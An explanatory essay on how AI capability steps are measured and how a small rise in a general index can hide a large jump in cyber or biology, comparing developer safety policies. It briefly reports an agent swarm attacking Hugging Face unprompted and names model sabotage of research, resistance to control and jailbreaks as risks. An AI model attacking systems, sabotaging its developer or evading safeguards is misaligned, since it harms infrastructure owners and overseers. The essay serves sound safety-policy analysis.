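# Uneven capability gains: when a small average step contains a large jump in one hazardous domain

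## What a capability step is and how its size is measured

A capability step is the difference in ability between one AI model and its successor. Each new model can usually do more than the last, but how much more depends on what one measures. The average step is the change in a single score that combines many abilities, while a domain step is the change in one field, such as breaking into computer systems. The two can differ considerably, just as a pupil's average mark may barely change in a year when her chemistry mark rises sharply.

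The difference now matters in practice because some proposals for developing AI safely would impose a step limit. This is a rule that caps how large a capability step may be before testing or safeguards are complete.

### Why anyone would want small steps

Nobody can tell from a large model's design how it will behave, so developers find out by testing it and watching it in use, and some of what they find surprises them. If a new model is only slightly stronger than one they have already tested, most of what they learned should still hold, and any failure should be a slightly worse version of one they have already survived. If the new model is far stronger, the old tests may not cover what it can do, and the first serious failure may be very large.

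In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026), who runs the leading AI developer Anthropic, tied this reasoning to a real failure. In July 2026 a swarm of agents (models that act on their own through software tools) from its rival OpenAI attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, though nobody had told them to. Nobody was hurt and the economic damage was minimal. Amodei thought that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm with the same bad aims might take over much of the internet's infrastructure and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He wants developers to slow down so that the work of preventing such failures can keep up.

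He also thinks that slowing down in 2023 would have made little sense. The models of that time could not act coherently in the world or deceive anyone effectively, so studying them would have taught little about dangerous ones. Lessons carry over between models when they are close in capability, and a step limit keeps them close. Anthropic faced the same difficulty with its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, first published in 2023, which set out safety levels for models that did not yet exist. The company admitted that it would have to start acting on many of the provisions before it could specify the rest.

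Limiting the size of each step does not by itself limit the speed of progress. Ten small steps in a month can add up to one big one, so a developer who wants time to learn between steps also needs a waiting rule. Landymore (2026), in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*, reports that Anthropic adopted a 14-day wait in November 2026 before using a new frontier model to improve later ones.

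The argument for small steps also rests on the assumption that a step that is small on the chosen measure makes little additional harm possible. Whether this is true depends partly on where a model's abilities come from.

### Pretraining and post-training

In pretraining, the first of two training stages, a model works through an enormous body of text, predicting each next token (a word or a piece of one). The training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make the correct token more probable. It doesn't single out subjects such as chemistry or programming, but the model learns whatever helps it predict text about them. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, describes this process as training a compressor, since a model that predicts text well can also store it in less space. He thinks most other techniques in modern AI only harness the intelligence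 that this one process produces.

Post-training is all the training that follows pre-training. Much of it is reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and training makes the better-scoring behaviour more likely. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, lists solving science problems, writing code and being a helpful and honest assistant among the things models learn at this stage. The developer does choose what to teach in post-training, though reinforcement learning works better for some subjects than others. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), it has driven gains in coding and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It is harder to apply where success is hard to define or takes a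 long time to show, as in choosing a new line of research.

### Measures of general capability

The oldest general measure in use is based on an input to the model, compute, which is the amount of arithmetic a training run performs. Effective compute adjusts this figure for better methods. It is the amount of arithmetic a fixed older method would have needed to get the same result. If a new technique halves the compute needed to reach a given performance, a run that uses as much compute as before counts as twice the effective compute. A developer can estimate effective compute during training, which helps with scheduling tests, but the estimate does not show which skills the extra compute improved.

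Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts unseen text after the first training stage. It is the average of −ln p over the tokens in that text, where p is the probability the model gave to the correct next token, so lower is better. A model that always gave the correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. Its perplexity, which is e raised to the power of the loss, would be 4, the same uncertainty as picking among four equally likely tokens. Log-perplexity is therefore the same as loss.

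OpenAI has published this figure for 13 of its models, measured on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of training. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) calculated in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* that the figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that. The series is useful for comparing one company's models. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that developers split text into tokens differently and train on different data, so their scores are not comparable. He also objects that loss covers only pretraining and so misses "at least half the picture".

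The time horizon measures how finished agents perform on practical tasks. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, pays skilled people to do a set of tasks and records how long each one takes. It then has an AI agent try the same tasks and fits a curve of the agent's chance of success against the human time. The 50% time horizon is the human time at which the curve gives the agent a 50% chance of success. For GPT-5, which OpenAI released in August 2025, it was about two hours and 17 minutes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that this is the time a person needs, and that the agent is usually several times faster. It also explains that the agent cannot necessarily do every two-hour job. The tasks come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, although the measure is treated as a general one, and METR expects horizons across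 all economically valuable work to differ by several orders of magnitude. Measuring strong models also requires long tasks. By May 2026 METR was warning that results above 16 hours were unreliable, and in November, Newsroom America reports, it added much longer and more open-ended tasks.

### How a capability index works

A benchmark is a fixed set of test problems. Every benchmark eventually reaches saturation, when models score so high that it no longer separates them. A capability index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks, old and new, into one number. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research institute Epoch AI. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index draws on 41 benchmarks. Not every model has been tested on every benchmark, but enough have been tested on several for the index to compare them all.

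The method comes from educational testing, where it goes by the name of item response theory. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), by Ho and colleagues, worked out the approach for AI models, and Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the current formula:

score(m,b) = σ(α_b(C_m − D_b)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x))

Here m is a model and b is a benchmark. C_m is the model's capability, which Epoch AI publishes as its ECI, and D_b is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale. The S-shaped function σ turns any number into a fraction between 0 and 1, so a model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty should score 50% on it. The slope α_b sets how fast scores rise around that point.

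Epoch AI illustrates the slope using two benchmarks with the same difficulty, 145.4. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine-learning problems, has a slope of 0.08, and ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles, has a slope of 0.21. A model that moves from 145 to 150 on the index should go from 49% to 59% on WeirdML and from 48% to 72% on ARC-AGI, so the same five-point step should produce a gain more than twice as large on ARC-AGI.

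Solving the formula for C_m gives an estimate of a model's capability from its score s on a benchmark: C_m = D_b + ln(s/(1 − s))/α_b. Suppose a new model scores 59% on WeirdML and 72% on ARC-AGI. The estimate is 145.4 + 0.364/0.08 from WeirdML and 145.4 + 0.944/0.21 from ARC-AGI, both about 150.

Suppose a model scores 65% on both WeirdML and ARC-AGI. Its WeirdML score implies a capability of 153, and its ARC-AGI score implies 148. No single capability value reproduces both scores, but if the two tests are equally noisy, the best fit is about 149. That is nearer to the ARC-AGI figure because ARC-AGI scores rise faster with capability and so give a more precise estimate of it. A model at 149 should score 57% on WeirdML and 68% on ARC-AGI, so this model is eight percentage points better than expected at WeirdML's kind of task and three points worse at ARC-AGI's. The index score of 149 doesn't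 show either difference.

In practice, nobody knows the difficulties and slopes beforehand. Epoch AI estimates them together with the capabilities, using only the table of benchmark scores, not release dates or computing budgets. The fitting procedure starts with a wide range for every unknown and finds which combinations make the observed scores likely, allowing some benchmarks to be noisier than others. Epoch AI leaves out any model with fewer than four scores between 10% and 90%. For each remaining model, it publishes an average estimate and a 90% interval.

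The zero and the unit of the index are conventions. Adding 100 to every capability and every difficulty doesn't change the scores the formula predicts, and neither does multiplying them all by ten and dividing every slope by ten. Epoch AI fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Twenty points is therefore the gap between those two models, and a model at 150 is not 15% more capable than one at 130. Whether a point stands for the same amount of ability everywhere on the scale is contested. Epoch AI found that the best score had risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, came out.

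Small steps are hard to see on such a scale. An Epoch AI table based on data up to December 2025 lists GPT-5.1 at 150.3 and GPT-5.2, released a month later, at 152.0. The interval for GPT-5.2 alone runs from 149 to 157. A regulator who capped steps at two points could not have told from these figures whether OpenAI had complied.

Anthropic keeps its own index, the AECI, built by the same method. According to a page of notes titled *Epoch AI*, it covers about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal to the company. Few tests link the internal data to the public data, so AECI scores can't be directly compared with Epoch AI's.

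The general measures can also give different sizes for the same step. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3. Their pretraining losses were roughly equal, but their scores on the capability index were 127 and 149, a larger gap than the one between Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Epoch AI's 2025 table puts the same models at about 128 and 147, so the size of a past step can shift by a few points from one set of estimates to another.

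### Limits, thresholds and triggers

A hazardous domain is a field in which a capable model could help cause mass harm. The usual examples are offensive cyber and biology. According to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, some developers name in advance the abilities they would consider intolerable without enough safeguards. One such ability is helping people with only basic technical training make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

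Rules about such abilities come in several forms, which people often confuse. A current example of a step limit is Pachocki's suggestion that developers agree on a series of "common limits", based on pretraining loss and other measurements. In Kaplan's summary, a developer would not cross each limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a given milestone. Each limit on its own is a ceiling, but the series works as a step limit because each ceiling is only some way above the last.

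A level threshold is a fixed level of ability in one domain at which a model requires safeguards, whether it got there in one leap or twenty small steps. AGORA's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy* summarises the version Anthropic adopted in October 2024, which requires a stricter standard of security and deployment for models that can help develop weapons of the kinds just mentioned. The policy has changed a good deal since then, and version 3.4 took effect in July 2026, but thresholds remain. In April 2026, Anthropic was still refining its definition of the threshold for AI that speeds up AI research.

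A test trigger is an amount of change in a model that requires its developer to repeat its dangerous-capability tests. In the 2023 text of its policy, Anthropic committed to testing its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run. It would also test them every three months to catch gains from further training and better tools. A trigger does not stop development by itself, and the developer carries on if the tests find nothing.

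That early policy used a general measure, effective compute, to determine when to test a model, and tests for particular dangers to determine what to do next. A step limit cannot separate these two roles so easily, because the quantity it caps is itself supposed to represent the danger. People who favour step limits therefore have to decide whether the cap can use a general measure, such as loss or a capability index, or whether each hazardous domain needs its own measure. Epoch AI already publishes separate indexes for software engineering and mathematics, but not for cyber or biology.

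A general cap on a model's index score would be much simpler to run, and it may be enough if the model's skill at hacking or virology always stays close to what that score predicts. But if that skill can rise far above the predicted level in a single release, a developer could comply with the cap and still ship the kind of jump it was meant to prevent.

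## How a small average step can contain a large jump in one domain

Anyone who knows how an index combines its scores can calculate how large a jump in one domain could accompany a small rise in the index. People who want one cap on general capability and people who want a cap for each hazardous domain agree on this arithmetic, but they disagree about how AI models improve.

### A weighted average

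The simplest capability index multiplies a model's score in each domain by a weight and adds up the results: I = Σ w_j c_j, where c_j is the score in domain j, w_j is its weight, and the weights sum to 1. The average step is then ΔI = Σ w_j Δ_j, where Δ_j is the domain step. Solving for a hazardous domain h gives

Δ_h = (ΔI − Σ_{j≠h} w_j Δ_j) / w_h

If only the hazardous domain's score changes, it changes by Δ_h = ΔI / w_h, where ΔI is the change in the index and w_h is the domain's weight. In an index of 20 equally weighted domains, each scored from 0 to 100, each weight is 0.05, so a 1-point rise in the index can come from a 20-point jump in one domain. The jump can be larger if other domains get worse. If the other 19 each fall by half a point, they lower the index by 0.475 points. For the index to still rise by 1 point, the hazardous domain must contribute 1.475 points, which requires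 a 29.5-point jump.

| Change in each of the other 19 domains | Change in the hazardous domain when the average step is 1 point |
|---|---|
| +1 | +1 |
| +0.5 | +10.5 |
| 0 | +20 |
| −0.5 | +29.5 |

Even a small cap on the average step can fail to limit the gain in a single domain. In this index, a model that went from 0 to 100 in one domain and stayed the same in the others would gain only 5 points overall, so a 5-point cap would allow even that jump.

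Real indexes have less even weights. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, publishes a weighted average of nine tests. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, version 5.0.1 gives knowledge work, coding, science and general ability a quarter of the weight each. None of the nine tests is devoted to offensive cyber or virology. Security is one of five topics in a set of 66 command-line tasks that carries 10% of the weight. If security makes up a fifth of those tasks, it accounts for 2% of the index, and a model that went from solving none of the security tasks to solving all of them would gain 2 points.

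Biology is slightly better represented in the index. Another test, with a weight of 15%, has 70 scientific research tasks, including 19 in the life sciences. Those 19 make up about 4% of the index, so a model would have to gain almost 25 percentage points on them, or solve between four and five more tasks, to raise the index by one point. A gain in biology might also slightly raise the score on the index's general-knowledge questions, which include health and science. But the 19 tasks cover the life sciences in general, so any one dangerous skill would have a smaller share of the index than they do.

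The same index shows how a loss elsewhere can hide a gain. Five per cent of the score depends on how rarely a model hallucinates, which here means giving a wrong answer when it could have admitted that it did not know. If a new model solves nearly five more of the life-science tasks than its predecessor but its hallucination rate is 20 points higher, the two changes cancel and the index stays the same.

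As with the ECI, the size of a point is partly a convention. Artificial Analysis converts one test's chess-style rating into a score by subtracting 500 and dividing by 2,000. A gain of 100 rating points therefore adds 5 points out of 100, but would add 10 if the divisor were 1,000.

If an index contains no test of a domain, w_h is zero and the index sets no bound on gains in that domain. Pretraining loss is also a weighted average, taken over tokens, and for some subjects the weight is close to zero. Suppose one token in a thousand of the test text concerned virology, and the loss on those tokens fell by 0.5. The overall loss would fall by 0.0005, which is too small to notice beside OpenAI's recent trend of about 0.156 a year. OpenAI's published series measures loss on its own code, where virology presumably has a weight of about zero. Kaplan points out that loss also doesn't reflect what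 a model learns in reinforcement learning.

Giving a hazardous domain more weight limits how far it can jump, but the weights must sum to 1, so raising one leaves less for the others. A domain with a weight of one half could jump only 2 points for each point of average step. If five hazardous domains shared the entire index, at least one would have a weight of 0.2 or less, and a 1-point step could still contain a 5-point jump there. The index would also no longer measure general capability.

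### A fitted index

The ECI and Anthropic's AECI instead use the S-shaped formula, in which only one property of a model, its general capability C, affects its expected scores. If a model is unusually good at hacking, most of that advantage ends up in the domain residual, the gap between the score the formula predicts and the score the model gets.

Suppose a cyber test has a slope of 1 and a difficulty one unit above the old model's capability. The formula predicts that the old model will score σ(−1), or 27%. The new model's general capability is 0.2 units higher, so it should score σ(−0.8), or 31%. Suppose it scores 73% instead. That score corresponds to a capability one unit above the test's difficulty, while the new model's general capability is 0.8 units below it. The residual is therefore about 1.8 units, nine times the general gain.

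These are the original units from *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, before Epoch AI rescaled them. In that paper, Ho and colleagues found that the best models were gaining about 0.55 units a year. At that rate, a general gain of 0.2 units takes about four months, and the unexplained 1.8 units would take more than three years.

An index that excludes the cyber test rises by 0.2 and doesn't reflect the jump at all, while one that includes it rises slightly more. Suppose there are 20 tests with the same difficulty, slope and noise, and the new model goes from 27% to 31% on 19 of them, as predicted. With the cyber test included, its average score would be 33%, and its best-fitting capability would be 0.3 units above the old model's. A cyber gain of 2 units, ten times the gain elsewhere, would therefore raise the index step from 0.2 to 0.3.

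The current version of the ECI can make a jump even less visible. Epoch AI estimates a separate noise level for each benchmark, and noisier benchmarks count for less in the estimate of C. The starting guess for a typical benchmark's noise implies that a model expected to score 31% will usually land within about 9 points of that. A score of 73% would then be 4.5 standard deviations above the prediction, which would be very surprising. On a benchmark with twice the noise, it would be only 2.3 standard deviations above. So if models often depart from the prediction in some domain, the fit will assign that domain's benchmarks a high noise level, and the next departure will look less remarkable. This is sensible for estimating general ability, but someone monitoring a hazardous domain would want those departures to get more attention.

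In its *FAQ*, Epoch AI compares the index to an IQ test, saying it is meant to capture a broad ability rather than specific skills. Epoch AI also warns that highly specialised models may score low even if they are very capable in their own domain.

Residuals appear in real data. Ho and colleagues found that Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing faults in real software. On GeoBench, which involves images, several Claude models did worse than predicted and Google's Gemini models did better. The researchers treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic and Google had trained for different things. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes a related pattern, which its author summed up as good at agentic tasks but bad at vision and perhaps at maths. This pattern is much smaller than the general one and only borderline significant,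 but a single index leaves it out.

Ho and colleagues' formula fits well overall. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it accounts for an average of 81% of the variation between models (R² = 0.81). But R² measures the fit across all the models, so it is a poor guide to how well the formula predicts any single release. If scores on a benchmark have a standard deviation of 25 points, an R² of 0.81 still leaves a typical error of about 11 points. In a group of 41 models, one model scoring 42 points above its prediction would lower R² by only about 0.07.

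### Three causes of a domain jump

The most direct way to produce a jump is to train for it. A developer might give a model thousands of automatically graded hacking exercises and reinforce the attempts that succeed. The model's cyber scores should then rise well above what its index score predicts, while its scores in unrelated domains stay near their predictions. The rise should appear between the copies of the model saved before and after this training, and on several cyber tests, including some the developer did not train on. If it appears on only one test, the model may have learned little beyond that test.

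Epoch AI, in a post written with policy writers at Google DeepMind, gives one such before-and-after comparison from mathematics. When reinforcement learning began, the Chinese model DeepSeek R1-Zero scored 10% on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for school pupils. After 8,000 training steps it scored 71%. The extra training used about a fifth as much compute as pretraining. These scores don't measure how the training affected the model's other skills.

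A jump can also occur when an ordinary general gain falls on a steep part of the domain's curve. On a test with a slope of 5, a model 0.4 units below the test's difficulty should score σ(−2), or 12%. A successor with a general gain of 0.4 units should score 50%, and the next one, after another gain of the same size, 88%. On a test of the same difficulty with a slope of 1, the first gain would raise the score only from 40% to 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI also differ in slope. By Epoch AI's figures, a model needs about 35 index points to climb from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI.

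Some of this steepness comes from the way people build tests. *A benchmark is a sensor* explains that a test whose questions are all about equally hard is very sensitive, but only over a narrow range of ability. Models quickly go from failing nearly all of it to passing nearly all of it. A different choice of questions would have produced a gentler curve from the same models.

But some of the jump may be real and would remain however the test was written. Suppose a model must get 20 steps in a row right to complete a break-in. If it succeeds at each step 90% of the time, it completes the break-in 12% of the time, but raising its success rate at each step to 97% raises that to 54%. A modest improvement in reliability at each step can therefore more than quadruple the chance that the whole attack works.

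When the curve is steep, the domain score rises sharply but the residual is close to zero. The new model scores about what the formula predicts for its general capability, and other developers' models show the same rise when they reach the same index score. Someone who watched only residuals would therefore miss the jump.

It can be hard to tell from published percentages whether a jump came from targeted training or a steep curve. The same Epoch AI post compares GPT-4o with o1-high, a reasoning model that OpenAI probably built on it with a small amount of extra training. Scores rose from 48% to 77% on GPQA Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, and from 50% to 95% on MATH Level 5. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* puts the two models 0.51 units apart in general capability. This general gain alone would explain the whole rise on GPQA Diamond if that test's slope were about 2.5,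 and the whole rise on MATH Level 5 if its slope were about 5.8. If the actual slopes are shallower, the training helped with these subjects more than with others.

The remaining cause is an improvement to the scaffold, the software around a model that lets it run programs, keep notes and try again after a failure. Such an improvement requires no further training of the model, and it can help a lot with one kind of task and not at all with others. Epoch AI cites Claude Code, which made Anthropic's Claude a far more capable programming assistant by giving it access to tools and databases.

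Apollo Research studies the abilities and risks of AI agents. Its paper *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* first predicts a model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, where users vote between chatbots' answers. It then uses that rating to predict the model's scores on tests of software engineering, hacking and AI research. The paper makes two forecasts for each test. The lower one is for an agent that nobody has tuned and that uses no extra computing power while it works. The higher one assumes more elicitation, which is the effort people put into tools, prompts and scaffolds to get the best performance out of a model. So the same general rating goes with two different predicted hacking scores, depending on the amount of elicitation.

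A gain from tools is fairly easy to identify, because it disappears when the tester removes the tools, and an older model given the same tools often shows some of it too. But testers have to record which tools each model used. Ho and colleagues took some of their data from outside sources that did not use the same scaffold for every model, so a residual may reflect only that one model had a better scaffold.

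Several causes may contribute at once. Suppose an old model scores 12% on a cyber test with a slope of 1, and its successor, using new tools, scores 73%, a rise of 3 units. The old model scores 27% when the tester gives it the new tools, so the tools account for 1 unit. The index rose by 0.4 units, which accounts for another 0.4. Targeted training would have to explain the other 1.6. The tester can check this by running the new model with the old tools. It should score 50% if the three parts add up. If it scores much less, the new model is getting more out of the tools than the old one could, and the gain can't be divided cleanly between tools and training.

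### What a developer can foresee

Of these causes, only targeted training is foreseeable from the developer's training plan. A company that plans to spend a month training a model on hacking exercises can schedule cyber tests beforehand for each saved copy of the model, or drop the exercises, and a regulator could ask to see the plan. The plan gives less warning if it lists only programming and the skill carries over to hacking.

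If the curve is steep, the plan may not mention the domain. In principle the developer could still predict the jump from the curve, but only by knowing where it gets steep, which is hard to find out before a model has reached that point. Ho and colleagues warn that they have probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest benchmarks, because few models have done well on them and most of the scores sit on the flat part of the curve. A score of 2% is equally consistent with a test that has a slope of 5 and a difficulty 0.8 units above the model's capability, and with one that has a slope of 1 and a difficulty 4 units above it. If the best models improve by 0.55 units a year, they would reach 50% in about a year and a half on the first test and about seven years on the second. The developer at the frontier is also the least able to check how other models fared.

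New tools may arrive months after the model, and another company may build them. A step limit that compares each model with its predecessor does not cover these tools, because the model itself has not changed.

Whether a general cap could help also depends on the cause of the jump. If the cause is a steep curve, a cap could help if it were tight enough. On a test with a slope of 5, keeping every rise below 10 percentage points would mean limiting each general step to about 0.08 units, or less than two months of progress at the rate above. On a test with a slope of 1, the limit could be 0.4 units. A general cap would therefore have to be tight enough for the steepest hazardous domain. If the cause is targeted training, a general cap is much weaker, because most of the gain doesn't show up in the index.

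### From possible to likely

This arithmetic doesn't show whether such jumps happen, or how often. The example of a 20-point jump assumes that one domain improves while the other 19 stay the same, but a developer that has trained a better model would usually expect gains in more than one domain. If Pachocki is right that most techniques only harness intelligence that comes from pretraining, large residuals should be uncommon.

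How widely domain steps usually scatter around the average matters more than how large a jump the average leaves room for. Suppose the scatter follows a bell curve. In any one release, a given domain then has about a 2% chance of landing two or more standard deviations above the average step. Over ten independent releases, the chance of this happening at least once is about 21%. How much this matters depends on the standard deviation. If it is 1 point, the domain's step exceeds the average by 2 points or slightly more, and a general cap would work well enough. If it is 10 points, the domain's step exceeds the average by 20 points or more.

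Correlations between benchmarks give only a rough idea of this number. Across 17 benchmarks, Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.68 between tests from different categories, not far below the 0.79 between tests from the same category. Models that rank high on one kind of test tend to rank high on others. But this pattern will appear in a comparison that includes both weak and strong models even if some releases improved very unevenly. Rank correlation also ignores the size of a gain, so a model already in first place on a cyber test could double its score without changing the correlation.

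## The case for setting limits domain by domain

Large jumps in hazardous domains may justify a separate limit for each domain even if they are rare. One jump may be enough if it lets thousands more people make a biological weapon, and a rule based only on the average gain across domains might allow it.

### Particular skills and particular safeguards

Even a very capable model harms people only through specific actions, such as talking a novice through growing a pathogen. Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's policy on severe risks, OpenAI tracks a capability closely only if it can measure that capability and trace a plausible route from it to the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or to hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. The harm must also be one that people could not have caused with the tools of 2021, and it must be immediate or impossible to remedy.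 In 2025 three fields qualified: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement (the ability to speed up AI research).

A model that gets much better at translation and tax law comes no closer to causing any of these harms, but a general cap might still delay it because its index score rises. Anthropic made a similar point in the May 2025 version of its policy, which described its approach as proportional, with the strictest safeguards on the models that pose the most risk and fewer restrictions on the rest.

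Safeguards also differ between domains. OpenAI has two thresholds in each domain, a lower one called High and an upper one called Critical. A model that reaches High in biology needs security against theft and, before release, protection against misuse. A model that reaches High in cybersecurity needs both, and large-scale internal use also requires protection against the model acting against OpenAI's wishes. A model that reaches High in AI self-improvement needs only security against theft.

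Different domains need different protections because the harms would happen in different ways. When Anthropic revised its security standard in May 2025, it explained that the danger in biology came from large numbers of people using an unguarded model, which they were more likely to get through a jailbreak (a way of wording requests that defeats the safeguards) than by theft. In AI research, the danger was that the model might sabotage the company's work. A filter on users' questions would help against bioterrorists but not against sabotage by the model. A safety team that knows only that the index has risen by two points cannot tell which protection to build.

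Capability gains of the same size can also carry different risks because defenders benefit from some skills more than others. In its October 2024 policy, Anthropic saw no clear reason to expect better defences to offset a model's help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. It was less sure about cyber, where the same skills might help people protect their systems, and left open whether stronger safeguards would be necessary. The 2023 version allowed a model to move down a safety level if defences improved. A limit for one domain can be adjusted when defences in that domain change, but a general cap would have to loosen or tighten for every domain at once.

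Scores in a single domain sometimes rise quickly. GPT-5 scored 27% on a capture-the-flag exercise, a hacking contest, in August 2025, and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max scored 76% in November, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). OpenAI responded by planning as though each new model might reach its High level in cybersecurity. It could do this because it looked at the cyber score separately, so a weak result in another field could not offset the rise.

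### How Anthropic's test trigger changed

Companies already act on much of this argument, but more in deciding what capability level calls for safeguards than in deciding how large a step may be. Anthropic's policy shows the difference well because the company has twice changed what triggers its tests.

Anthropic's 2023 trigger for testing was general. Tests were due after a fourfold rise in effective compute or after three months, whichever came first, and Anthropic planned to estimate effective compute from measures such as loss on a test set. It designed the tests to give early warning and aimed for a sixfold buffer. If a skill becomes dangerous at an effective compute of C, the tests should give warning from C/6. A model tested just below that point without a warning would next be tested at four times as much effective compute, or about two thirds of C. Effective compute could then grow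 by about half while the tests run before it reached C.

If a test showed warning signs and stronger safeguards were not ready, Anthropic would pause training. If the model had already passed the dangerous level, the company would lock down the weights (the internal numbers that make up the model), and its executives would consider deleting them.

The buffer works only if the dangerous skill grows in line with effective compute. Suppose a month of targeted training improved one skill as much as a tenfold increase in compute would, but barely changed the loss. A model that started just below C/6 would reach about 1.7 times C in that skill without setting off the fourfold trigger. Only the three-month rule would catch it, possibly weeks late. In its 2024 review, Anthropic admitted that it had not designed its tests in one domain to establish the sixfold buffer. It thought this posed little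 risk because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, but added that it might need proper numerical predictions later.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy tied the trigger for comprehensive testing more closely to hazardous domains. A model now needed this testing if it did notably better on automated tests in "risk-relevant domains". Anthropic defined notably better as a gain equivalent to at least four times the effective compute. Suppose the scores of older models imply that four times the compute raises a biology test score from 40% to 50%. A new model that scores 50% then meets the fourfold threshold on that test, however much compute its developer used.

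This was only a partial move to domain steps. For pretraining, Anthropic planned to track effective compute on a weighted mixture of data relevant to its thresholds, such as coding and science, and called the method an open research question. A weighted mixture can hide a jump in one domain, as an index can, although each subject has more weight when there are fewer of them.

Six months of accumulated fine-tuning and better elicitation would also trigger the tests. Anthropic counted these in calendar time because it had no measure of how much they improved a model. The interval had been three months, but the company found that frequent testing took time its teams could have spent improving the tests. It had also finished one round three days late. The May 2025 version kept the six-month trigger.

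A footnote to the 2024 policy came close to a true step limit. If a model was just below a threshold, the company's Responsible Scaling Officer could limit further training to less than the usual fourfold increase until the stronger safeguards were in place. The rule was optional and the policy gave no figure for the smaller step, but it let the company restrict the next round of training based on how close the model was to the threshold in one hazardous domain.

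Version 3.0, in February 2026, was a complete rewrite, and version 3.4, which took effect in July, no longer contains the fourfold figure. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report on its models every three to six months. Between reports, it publishes a separate analysis if it releases a model it considers "significantly more capable" than all those whose risks it has already analysed publicly. It must also publish one within 30 days of deciding that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or of automating research. Neither rule sets a numerical threshold, so Anthropic decides what counts as significant, and an outsider who thought a model's biology capabilities had jumped would have no agreed figure to cite.

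The thresholds in version 3.4 are still mostly specific to domains. Two cover help with chemical and biological weapons, one for people with basic training and the other for well-funded teams designing new weapons. A third concerns AI systems that could carry out serious sabotage in important settings. The last concerns automated research and uses a general measure. Anthropic would consider it crossed if its models could replace its whole research staff at competitive cost, or if AI itself appeared to have doubled the rate of progress in "aggregate capabilities". If normal progress multiplied effective compute by nine in a year, doubling the rate would mean multiplying it by about 81. A general measure makes sense here because this threshold guards against faster progress in everything.

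Anthropic has also changed what it promises to do at a threshold. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports that the company originally committed to pause if it could not put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic now separates its own plans from the stronger measures it recommends for the whole industry, which it says it cannot commit to unilaterally. It would still delay a highly capable model if it had clear evidence that no competitor was close behind.

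### OpenAI, Google DeepMind and the EU Code

OpenAI relies less on measuring how much a model has changed. Under its 2025 framework, it tests models for the tracked capabilities at each deployment the framework covers, so a release can trigger tests even if the model has barely changed. A model that reaches the High threshold must have adequate safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical threshold must have them during development. In 2025 OpenAI had not yet specified the safeguards for Critical, and until it did, it was to halt further development of any model that reached that level.

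OpenAI's clearest numerical threshold, like Anthropic's, concerns the speed of AI research. One sign of Critical self-improvement would be a model that produced a generation's improvement, such as the one from OpenAI's o1 to its o3, in a fifth of the time it took in 2024, and kept up that pace for several months. The thresholds for biology and cybersecurity describe what a model could do or help someone do, without giving a score.

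Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* uses critical capability levels. The September 2025 version sets them for cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, machine-learning research and the same four kinds of weapons, and includes an exploratory approach to models that might resist human control. The company sets an alert threshold on its tests below each critical level, so that it should notice when a model is getting close, before the model can reach that level between rounds of testing. The May 2024 version had a general trigger much like Anthropic's, under which the company aimed to test after every sixfold increase in effective compute and every three months of fine-tuning.

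Developers can voluntarily sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code covers four categories of risk, which are cyberattacks, chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, harmful manipulation, and loss of human control over AI. Signatories divide each category into tiers and leave a safety margin when deciding whether a risk is acceptable.

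OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its arrangements under the Code, gives examples of the margins in practice. OpenAI treats the best result it can get from a model in one round of testing as a minimum, since better tools may later bring out more capability. It has also treated models as having crossed a threshold when it could not rule this out, even without direct evidence that they had. Its tiers for harmful manipulation are still exploratory, and it thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

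The Code also lets a developer skip some of the assessment work, including testing by independent outsiders, for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one it has already fully assessed. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher than the old one, apart from a negligible margin of error, on every one of a set of light benchmarks relevant to the risk. If Δ_j is the change on benchmark j, the condition is roughly max_j Δ_j ≤ 0. Unlike a weighted index, this rule does not let a fall on one benchmark offset a rise on another, so a model that jumped on a single virology test would lose the exemption. The developer would then have to do the full assessment, but could still release the model if it found the risk acceptable.

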